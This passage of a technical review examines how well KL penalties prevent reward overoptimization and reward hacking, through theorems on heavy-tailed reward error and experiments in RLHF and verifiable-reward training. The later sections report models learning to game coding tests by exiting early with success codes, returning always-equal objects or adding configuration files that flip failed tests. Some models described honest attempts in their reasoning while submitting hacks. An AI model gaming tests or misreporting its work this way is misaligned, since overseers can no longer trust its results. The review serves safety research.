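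Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The results therefore support the general shape of the curve more than the formula's logarithmic term.

How far performance fell depended on the loss and the size of the model. IPO trains the model toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses instead of an ever larger one. It reached lower KL than the other methods at the same β, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately with all three methods. This differs from Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly affected overoptimization. The difference is probably because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward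 model, so a small policy is also a poor reward model.

In PPO, the policy generates new responses during training and can find ones that the reward model scores too highly. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so a fall in true reward needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the DPO loss leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. The loss is lowest whenever the first two remain equally likely. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 therefore give the same loss as 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, for every β. The second policy nearly always gives the unrated response, and its KL from the reference is about three times as large.

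An explicit KL penalty would distinguish the two policies, because it is an average over the policy's own outputs. The β in DPO acts only on the responses in the dataset. As a result, when Rafailov and colleagues tested a toy problem with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data, at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

### Length under a stronger penalty

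Long answers are the most thoroughly studied hack in RLHF, and Lambert's 2026 textbook still uses them as a standard example. Length is not always a hack, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, their models' win rate against human-written summaries fell by only about 5 percentage points, and the larger model still won about 65% of comparisons. But their reward model overvalued length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

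Earlier we saw that a model can double its average response length with a KL divergence of about 0.31 nats, which suggests that increases in length should survive a strong penalty better than most other changes. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found that response length was a better predictor of the log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference in models with tighter KL budgets, and also in smaller models. Adding a correction for length to the DPO loss changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization.

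In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested a stronger penalty in ordinary RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). They tripled β from 0.04 to 0.12 and went no higher because larger values interfered with training. Language models compared the outputs with those of the model trained at β = 0.04.

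| Dataset | Tokens, original model | Tokens, β = 0.04 | Tokens, β = 0.12 | Win rate of original against β = 0.04 | Win rate of β = 0.12 against β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 42% | 45% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 42% | 45% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 37% | 43% |

The stronger penalty removed most of the extra length on WebGPT but had almost no effect on length on the other two datasets. On all three datasets, the annotators preferred the model trained with the weaker penalty, though they may themselves favour long answers.

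Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the reward gain remained when they compared only responses of similar length. On WebGPT with β = 0.04, reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that remained. With β = 0.12, it rose by 0.20, and 0.03 remained. The stronger penalty removed much of the gain from length but added little other improvement. With the stronger penalty, the share of the gain that did not come from length rose from 2% to 15% on WebGPT and from 53% to 57% on Stack, but fell from 27% to 19% on RLCD.

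The penalty did better in another of their experiments, which replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. With the usual penalty, the model beat the original in 64% of comparisons on RLCD, about the same as a model trained on the learned reward. Without the penalty, the win rate was 51%, although the responses were much longer, at 163 tokens compared with 98. The penalty also helped on WebGPT, where the win rate was 56% with it and 53% without, but hardly at all on Stack. Singhal and colleagues suggest that repetitive padding would raise KL more than added detail, so the penalty steers the model toward detail. If so, the penalty can do more than stop a run early. But they did not compare the two runs at the same KL, so stopping the unpenalized run sooner might have worked as well.

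Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of penalties in *ODIN*. The paper mainly proposes a reward model that separates length from quality, but it first examines how much developers can achieve by tuning an ordinary one. The team trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with PPO at β = 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, but did not finish every run at the lowest value. They also varied several other settings. To measure quality, they had GPT-4 compare the responses with the original model's on 300 prompts, then calculated a win score of 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

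A larger β kept responses from growing too long, but it also kept the policy closer to the original model and lowered the win score. Some of that drop may not reflect lower quality, because GPT-4 may favour long answers. The team therefore compared the settings' win scores at the same average length. By that measure, β made little difference near the original model's length once the team also capped the reward for any single response.

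The formula for the optimal policy suggests that even the team's largest β, 0.02, was a weak defence. At that value, a hack that starts out a thousand times rarer than an ordinary response becomes more likely than it with a reward advantage of only 0.14, far below the caps of 2 and 4 that the team tried. A cap limits how much a hack can gain, however rare it was at first. It can also limit good responses, and when the team set a cap of 1 with another training algorithm, the model had trouble learning at all.

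## When can a KL penalty be proved to work, and when to fail?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, but experiments on one set of reward models cannot settle what will happen with another. Proofs can, as long as their assumptions hold. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the proxy reward of a response into two parts:

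r = V + X

V is the true reward and X is the error. The results depend on how often the reference policy produces responses with a very large X.

An error X is *heavy-tailed* if P(X > t), the probability that it exceeds t, shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(at) P(X > t) goes to infinity as t grows, for every a > 0. Power laws such as t⁻³ meet this condition, but normal and exponential distributions do not and are called *light-tailed*. A model with a length limit has only finitely many possible responses, so its error has a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed by this definition. Kwa and colleagues therefore count an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to very large values.

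### A large reward for almost no KL

Suppose that P(X > t) = t⁻³ under the reference policy, for t of 1 or more. Pick a large t and construct a new policy that produces responses with an error above t with probability 10/t, and scales down all other responses in proportion. With this distribution, the errors above t average 1.5t. These responses therefore add about 10/t × 1.5t = 15 to the proxy reward, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence is

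(10/t) ln(10t²) + (1 − 10/t) ln[(1 − 10/t) / (1 − t⁻³)]

which shrinks toward zero as t grows.

| t | Share of responses with error above t | Their average error | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,500 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 15,000 | 15 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 150,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1,500,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |

The policy in the last row behaves like the reference 99,999 times in 100,000. If the policy at t = 1,000,000 produced these responses with probability 1,000/t instead of 10/t, the proxy reward would rise by 1,500 instead of 15, at a KL of about 0.03 nats.

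Theorem 1 in Kwa and colleagues' paper extends this to every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any such distribution, there is another with a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the first as small as you like. The proof raises the probability that X exceeds t to c/t, for a constant c. Every value in that region is larger than t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The KL is at most about (c/t) ln[1/P(X > t)]. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL goes to zero as t grows.

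Theorem 3 extends the result from distributions of numbers to language models. A model writes by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore multiply the probability of every complete response by one factor if its reward is above t and by another if it is below, then work out the token probabilities that produce this distribution. Responses within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original policies equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions.

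If the error is independent of true reward, the new policy's average true reward equals the reference policy's, because we selected responses by their error alone. Without independence, the new policy's average still approaches the reference policy's as the KL shrinks, provided that true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the theorem shows only that the developer loses the benefit of training, since the model is on average about as good as it was before.

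Raising β does not remove these policies. The formula for the optimal policy divides by Z, the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses y. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula gives no policy and the penalized objective has no maximum.

### What light tails guarantee

The same quantity Z gives a positive result when the tails are light. The derivation of the optimal policy showed that no policy can have an objective J above β ln Z. If the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then β ln Z = μ + σ²/(2β). For any policy π, therefore,

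E_π[r] − μ ≤ β KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, β = σ/√(2 KL). The result is

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2 KL)

The proxy reward can rise by at most 0.55σ at the KL in the table's first row, and by at most 0.024σ at the KL in the last row. A gain of 15σ would require a KL of at least 112.5 nats. Theorem 2 in Kwa and colleagues' paper gives the general result that, with light tails, limiting the KL limits the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does. The proof uses the fact that reweighting the reference exponentially by reward gives the highest mean reward at a given KL, and light tails keep that mean finite.

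*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the √KL bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For somewhat heavier tails, the bound gains a term proportional to KL. At a given KL, the bound depends only on the rewards of the reference policy's responses, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it.

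The bound also applies to true reward, and it limits falls as well as rises. If true reward has normal tails under the reference policy, no policy at a given KL can lower it by more than σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of true reward. This may be the best general guarantee that a KL penalty offers, because it assumes nothing about the proxy. But it is loose: at the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used as targets, it allows a fall of 3.5 to 4.5 standard deviations. For a true reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the fall to √(KL/2), which rules out nothing from 2 nats upward, where it reaches the full range of the reward.

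Under stronger assumptions, Theorem 4 guarantees more than a limit on losses: it guarantees that training will help. If true reward V and error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove this by splitting responses at the median proxy reward, but the formula for the optimal policy gives a shorter argument. The weight exp(r/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), and because V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. True reward therefore improves exactly as much as it would if the developer trained on it directly with the same β. The error only adds to the KL. If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, for example, training at β = 0.5 raises true reward by 2 at a KL of 4 nats, whereas training without the error would take 2 nats.

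The theorem's guarantee of unlimited improvement holds only when the error's tails are lighter than any exponential. Exponential tails count as light under the theorem, but with an error tail of e^(−t/b), Z becomes infinite once β falls to b. There is then no optimal policy, so lowering β improves true reward only until β reaches b.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found the same division for best-of-n sampling, assuming a bounded true reward and independent error. As n grows, true reward approaches its maximum if the error is normally distributed and plateaus if the error has exponential tails. If the error is heavy-tailed, true reward eventually returns to the average of a random draw. In simulations with n up to 512, true reward had visibly started to fall for all the heaviest-tailed errors. It was still rising in one milder case where the theory also predicts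 a fall, so a long stretch of improvement does not rule out a later decline.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They measured the proxy reward because nobody can observe the error X separately. If the reward is light-tailed, the error very probably is too, because heavy tails in the error and in the true utility V would otherwise have to cancel out.

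They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. The small model's scores looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that might have indicated a heavy tail. They then had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens at temperature 1, which means sampling from its unmodified probabilities. Starling's scores for these responses looked roughly normal. This test is more relevant because a chat model is a far more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

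Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the team also ran an adversarial search that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's responses, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would gain only 0.026 in proxy reward. The sequence was too improbable and its reward too small for catastrophic Goodhart, which needs enormous rewards that are only moderately improbable.

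These results are reassuring about the two models, but the samples could not have ruled out a rare heavy-tailed component. If one response in a million had an error from the t⁻³ distribution and the rest had normal error, a sample of 16,000 would miss the heavy-tailed component 98% of the time. A policy could still gain 15 in proxy reward at t = 1,000,000, and the KL would rise only from 0.0003 to 0.0004 nats. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a tiny part of the space of possible responses. They also expect that future sources of reward could be heavier-tailed, since many real-world quantities are.

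### Would training find these policies?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that bad policies exist, but not that training leads to them. In the worked example, the reference policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses and an error above 1,000,000 once in 10¹⁸. Reinforcement learning reinforces only what the policy has tried, so it would have to reach such extreme responses through milder ones. If it did, they would be easy to spot in a log of rewards, where even a rare score of 1,500,000 stands out. Checking the log is less useful if people cannot inspect the rewards, or if a model infers how the reward is computed and produces a rare hack without having tried it before.

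Kwa and colleagues think KL and proxy reward would more likely grow together during training, in which case true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a fixed target. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. To raise the proxy reward at constant KL, it can make the hacks more extreme and compensate by making them rarer or by lowering quality. Once most of the proxy reward comes from hacks, lowering quality sacrifices less of that reward. This argument is informal, and they did not test it. Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure but has drawbacks of its own.

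The theorems also don't settle what happens when true reward is heavy-tailed too. KL then limits the expected value of neither true reward nor error, so a policy very close to the reference could have an enormous true reward, an enormously negative one, or any mixture of error and benefit. The outcome depends on how true reward and error are related and which high-scoring responses training favours. If the two are independent, for example, selecting responses above a very high proxy score mostly selects for whichever has the heavier tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that KL fails with heavy tails, and proves finite bounds on proxy reward for a different divergence. Its assumptions allow tails heavier than exponential but exclude power laws such as t⁻³.

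### Light tails without independence

If reward models have light-tailed error, Theorem 4 seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that true reward eventually falls. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error in those experiments depended on true reward. Optimizing a policy toward large errors may then lead mainly to bad responses, such as ones full of flattery or padding.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses a simple case in which correct and incorrect answers both receive normally distributed scores. Correct answers score higher on average, but incorrect answers' scores vary more. As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n first rises and then falls, because the very highest scores mostly belong to incorrect answers.

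We can apply the same assumptions to a KL penalty. Let μ_c and σ_c be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w those of incorrect ones. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp[(μ_c − μ_w)/β − (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2β²)]

Accuracy rises when β is large, because the difference in means dominates, and falls when β is small, because the difference in spread dominates. The table uses means of 1 and 0, standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and a reference policy that is right half the time.

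| Policy | Correct answers | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| β = 1.25 | 60% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| β = 0.625 | 50% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| β = 0.4 | 20% | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 9.0 | 18.7 |

Everything in this example is light-tailed, and the proxy scores correct answers higher on average. Yet at 6.5 nats, within Ziegler and colleagues' range of targets, the optimal policy is correct only 20% of the time. The penalty helps only if β is large enough to keep the policy near the peak at 0.5 nats.

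Gui, Shao and colleagues prove a more general version for best-of-n. If the proxy's error is normally distributed but its spread varies with true reward, best-of-n with a large enough n selects responses from the level of true reward where the spread is greatest, even if that level is the lowest. In one of their simulations, the proxy had a rank accuracy of 0.83 and best-of-n's performance still declined.

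An unbiased proxy would not solve the problem either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of true reward, but strong optimization selects almost entirely from the noisy middle range. In the limit, true reward approaches 1, not 0 as they state, because responses near the top of that range keep an advantage over the others. Either way, true reward stops improving, whereas it would grow without limit if the error were independent of true reward.

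Mroueh derives an upper bound on true reward that can fall as KL grows. The bound is the proxy's σ√(2 KL) bound minus a term proportional to the KL of the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. This resembles the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, which subtracts a loss proportional to KL from a gain proportional to √KL. But the derivation assumes that the proxy increasingly overrates responses as the policy moves away from the reference policy, so it restates the cause of overoptimization mathematically without explaining it.

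### Why low error on test data is not enough

Checking that the reward model is accurate on responses from the reference policy does not rule out these failures, because a KL penalty still lets the trained policy concentrate on responses that such a check would rarely include.

Let q be the reference policy's total probability for responses that the proxy badly overrates, and let p be their share under the trained policy. The definition of KL implies

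p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

Better accuracy (a smaller q) lowers this limit only logarithmically. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a policy can produce only overrated responses if the reference produces them once in 22,026 times. A test set of 10,000 reference responses would contain none of them about 64% of the time. At 1 nat, overrated responses that the reference produces once in a million times can still reach about 9.5% of the policy's output. To keep their share below 1% at 10 nats for every possible policy, q would have to be below about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁶, which no test set could confirm.

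Low average error on the reference policy's responses therefore does not guarantee low *regret*, the gap between the true reward training achieves and the best it could have achieved. This is a worst-case result. Training moves toward the overrated responses only if it finds them and their proxy reward outweighs the penalty.

Testing the reward model with best-of-n at small n can also miss defects in rare, high-scoring responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that changing the quality of the top-scoring fraction δ of responses alters best-of-n's average true reward by at most nδ times the range of true reward. With n = 100, a defect in the top millionth of scores changes the average by at most 0.01% of the range. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) adds a separate term to its bounds on RLHF for reward error on the trained policy's own responses,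 to account for the change of distribution. To use such a bound, a developer needs evidence about those responses, which a test on the reference policy's outputs does not provide.

### A reference that imitates people

In the cases so far, the reference policy is harmless and the errors are in the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in the reference policy itself. It shows that staying close to a language model that began as a predictor of human text does not guarantee staying close to what humans would do.

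Suppose the humans never take a certain action, and a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 0.01%. The model is an excellent imitation, with KL(human ‖ model) of only 0.0001 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero KL from it, but its KL from the humans is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do. Imitation training mainly penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people do, and penalizes it much less for giving a small probability to things they don't do.

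Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human data and gives shorter programs more weight. This is called Solomonoff induction, and no real computer can carry it out. Any explanation of how the humans behave has a variant that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that they will act to maximize the agent's reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer. Both fit the data so far equally well, so the imitator must keep giving the variant some weight.

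If the variant needs Δ extra bits, its weight is at least about 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. A trained policy can then follow the variant once the new event occurs, at a total KL of roughly 0.69Δ nats. With 20 extra bits, the total would be about 14 nats, however long the agent runs. More human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

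To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, using the base version of Mixtral-8x7B as both the reference policy and the simulated student. The agent received reward when a sentiment classifier judged the student's replies positive. With an ordinary KL penalty, a small β failed to restrain the agent once it discovered a high-scoring strategy, and a β large enough to restrain it prevented it from learning. They instead built a policy whose total KL from the reference policy could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

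The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a silent exchange collected a steady reward. Most of the agents' KL came from the first few empty messages. After that, the base model also predicted silence, so continuing it added very little KL. Longer episodes with the same total KL limit allowed less KL per token, but silence did not become less common, and for the 20-nat agents it became more common. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and to that of the 10-nat agents in 85%.

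Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly answering with silence, so these policies were probably more than 10 nats from human behaviour. This is plausible, but they could not measure it. The experiment also does not confirm the whole theorem, which relies on reward-maximizing behaviour being simple in general, whereas the experiment tested only silence, a simple pattern that was easy to continue. Still, the rewards were bounded between 0 and 1, so the result shows that a KL limit can fail even without heavy tails.

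They also prove that a KL constraint would work with a different kind of imitator. This imitator gives each action the *lowest* probability that any plausible explanation of human behaviour assigns it, rather than an average. If the true explanation is among those considered, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans would. A policy's KL from this imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the humans, so limiting the first also limits the second and rules out any action the humans would never take. The probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a human for help with the remainder. Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea because nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate such an imitator. An ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is a strong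 argument that it covers every important explanation.

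## Does the penalty stop hacking when rewards come from tests and answer checkers?

A reward model can score a hack so far above any ordinary response that the extra reward outweighs the KL penalty for writing something rare under the reference policy. In RLVR, a hack often has no such advantage, because a test suite that returns only pass or fail gives a hacked program the same score as one that solves the problem. The KL penalty is then the only part of the training objective that distinguishes the two programs, and it does so by how often the reference policy writes each one.

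### Why β does not change the mix of passing responses

Let a response earn 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing response by e^(1/β)/Z and the probability of every failing response by 1/Z. For any one prompt, therefore,

π⋆(hack) / π⋆(honest) = π_ref(hack) / π_ref(honest)

The coefficient β determines how often the policy passes, but not what share of those passes are hacks. For example, on a hard problem the reference policy might write an honest solution 0.2% of the time and a hack that passes 1% of the time.

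| Policy | Honest passes | Hacked passes | Hacks as a share of passes | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2% | 1.0% | 83% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 83% | 0.01 |
| β = 0.3 | 4.2% | 21.2% | 83% | 0.57 |
| β = 0.2 | 10.7% | 53.6% | 83% | 2.20 |
| β = 0.1 | 16.6% | 83.0% | 83% | 4.38 |

A stronger penalty reduces the number of hacks only by reducing the number of passes. With the same mix, a policy that always passes is only ln(1/0.012), or 4.4 nats, from the reference, so the targets of 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used would not restrict it.

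In the earlier example with a reward model, true reward peaked at an intermediate β, which cannot happen here. If true reward is 1 for an honest solution, 0 for a failure and −c for a hack, passing responses have an average true reward of (1 − 5c)/6 at every β. When c is below 0.2, a weaker penalty always gives higher true reward. When c is above 0.2, training lowers true reward at every β, and a weaker penalty lowers it more.

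The same result holds if the training code penalizes forward KL by mistake. The optimum then multiplies each reference probability by β/(λ − r), which is again the same for every response that passes.

The overall mix of hacks and honest solutions can change even when the mix on each problem stays the same. For example, if we add an easy problem that the reference policy solves honestly 40% of the time and hacks 1% of the time, hacks make up 5% of the reference policy's passes across the two problems. That share rises to 19% at β = 0.3 and approaches 43% as β approaches zero, because the hard problem contributes more of the passes. Someone who tracked only the overall hack rate would wrongly conclude that training had taught the model to prefer hacks.

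The result also fails when tests give partial credit. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a hack that passes all ten tests earns 0.2 more than an honest program that passes eight. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the hack rather than the honest program by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### How real training departs from the optimum

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use the pass/fail result as a baseline in *Wrong the Same Way*. They point out that RLVR, at its optimum, filters what the model already does, so the model inherits its hacks from the reference. But real training takes small gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps do not preserve the reference's mix of passing answers.

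One reason applies even to a single prompt. Without a penalty, and with separate parameters for each prompt, the log-ratio of two passing responses, ln [π(hack) / π(honest)], changes at a rate proportional to

[π(hack) − π(honest)] × (1 − pass rate)

Whichever response is already more common gains on the other. Suppose the policy for the hard problem above has one adjustable parameter per response, with all failures counted as one response. When the pass rate reaches 90%, hacks make up 99% of passes, and the policy writes the honest solution only 0.8% of the time, compared with 15% at the penalized optimum with the same pass rate. If the reference policy had instead written honest solutions five times as often as hacks, the same process would have nearly eliminated the hacks. A penalty strong enough to hold the policy at the optimum would preserve the original ratio of hacks to honest solutions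 in both cases, so it would leave fewer hacks in the first case but more in the second.

The other reason is that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Suppose an answer checker wrongly accepts "99" as the answer to 7 × 8. Training on that prompt makes "99" more likely for other multiplications too. The checker rejects "99" on those other prompts, and training on them makes it less likely everywhere, including for 7 × 8. If the checker instead accepted the wrong answer on most prompts, training would make that answer more likely overall.

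Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues derive a threshold for this effect. Training pushes the model toward the wrong answer when the weighted share of prompts on which that answer passes exceeds the model's current pass rate. A prompt gets more weight if the model often gives the wrong answer there and if updates on it carry over strongly to other prompts. Because the pass rate rises during training, a model can learn a hack early and unlearn it later.

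One experiment tested this in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. A transformer with 101,706 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems by choosing among 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's number of errors fixed. Before reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy was 44%, and wrong answers made up 12.8% of its accepted responses, averaged over problems.

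When each problem had its own wrong answer (a narrow hack), training without a penalty reduced that share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer (a universal hack), the share ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%. The ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, which was below the starting value. At the next higher learning rate, the universal hack increased in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. With GRPO and eight sampled responses per prompt, it increased by 66 points, while the narrow hacks again declined.

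To check that sharing the transformer was responsible, the team gave each problem its own copy. The number of problems that accepted a wrong answer then made almost no difference, and even the universal hack declined. The control is convincing because the architecture and starting point were the same. But whether a hack grows or declines also depends on step size. At the two highest learning rates with the standard Adam optimizer, training amplified the narrow hacks as well.

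The team then added a KL penalty to the runs with narrow hacks. At β = 0.3, the share of hacks among accepted responses returned to its starting value, as the formula predicts. This undid a beneficial change, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Part of the loss comes from problems the original model rarely passed. With this penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of passing by 28, which raises a 5% pass rate only to 60%.

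A penalty would work against a hack that training amplifies. Li and colleagues conclude that it holds the model to the base model's mix of accepted responses, which is useful only if training would otherwise produce a worse mix. Developers usually don't know in advance whether it will.

Their last experiment compared two repairs to a checker that had both kinds of error. Both repairs removed the same number of accepted wrong answers, but one fixed the error shared by all problems and the other fixed the scattered errors. Fixing the shared error led to 98.7% accuracy, against 90.9% for fixing the scattered ones, and the gap grew to 38 percentage points at a higher learning rate. The checker's own reward was at least 0.973 in every condition, so the training curve would not have shown which repair was better.

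All these results come from a very small model with two-token answers, and the researchers planted the hacks through supervised training. They suggest that sharing may explain why studies of larger models disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacks or only passes them on, but they have not tested this.

### Open models on hackable coding problems

Hacks on coding tests often work on any problem. For example, a program that exits with a success code before the tests run will always pass, so the small-scale results suggest that training should amplify this hack.

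MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack tests in the company's production training environments also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations. Anthropic has not published the details of that training, so we can't tell whether a KL penalty was absent, weak or ineffective. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, repeated the work with open models and varied β. They trained two Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion) for their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

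The models wrote programs for competitive programming problems from CodeContests. The team left three loopholes in the tests. A program could exit early with a success code, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changes failed tests to passed ones. In the main comparison, the system prompt included a description of these hacks and an instruction not to use them. The team trained the models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, at β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

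All four models learned to hack at most values of β. Olmo 7B reached similar hacking rates at β = 0 and β = 0.02. One run of the 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and then stopped. In a wider sweep on that model, up to β = 0.1, lower values led to earlier and more consistent hacking. The penalty therefore seems to have delayed hacking more than it prevented it. In preliminary comparisons, models trained with a penalty were also more likely to describe an honest attempt in their reasoning while submitting a hack.

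These results are close to what the formula predicts. Even if a pass were worth only one point, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 would multiply the odds of passing by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A hack described in the prompt is never rare enough for such a weak penalty to suppress it. The team had also removed problems that a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could solve in one try, leaving a set on which Sonnet scored about 5%. The smaller Olmo model would have found few honest solutions to these problems, so hacks could make up most of its passes even if training didn't change the ratio of hacks to honest solutions.

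The sweep also shouldn't be treated as a clean test of the standard penalty because its KL gradients may have been wrong. Shah and colleagues report that incorrect KL gradients have spread to widely used public libraries, including TRL, on which Golechha and colleagues built their training code. Some of the runs may have penalized something closer to forward KL. The pass/fail formula gives the same mix either way, but the speed of learning could differ.

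The team also ran a version in which the prompt did not mention hacks. They first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing hacks, then ran reinforcement learning with β = 0. Both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did, in two runs each, so removing the penalty is not enough to produce hacking. Before reinforcement learning, the document-trained models hacked extremely rarely unless prompted to, and the team had to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more responses per problem, before any of them learned to hack. But when Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a more diverse set of hackable coding environments in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, both reliably learned to hack.

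In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on 1,461 hard CodeContests problems, and all four learned to hack both with and without a KL penalty. They mainly studied how hacks spread from one coding agent to another, but first had to produce agents that hacked. They used no penalty when the system prompt described the hacks, and a penalty with β = 0.01 when the models had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents.

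Hu and colleagues ran each program through a second evaluator without the loopholes to separate hacks from real solutions. In the prompted runs, the pass rate rose on the tests with loopholes but stayed near zero on the second evaluator, so almost every pass was a hack. Telling the models not to hack delayed hacking and somewhat reduced it. The two settings also differed in their starting models, prompts and number of responses sampled per problem, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of β. But the runs with synthetic documents show that a penalty of 0.01 failed to prevent hacking.

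The reference policy in those runs was the model just before reinforcement learning, after it had been trained on the documents about hacks. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to a model that was already able to cheat.

### How much depends on the reference model

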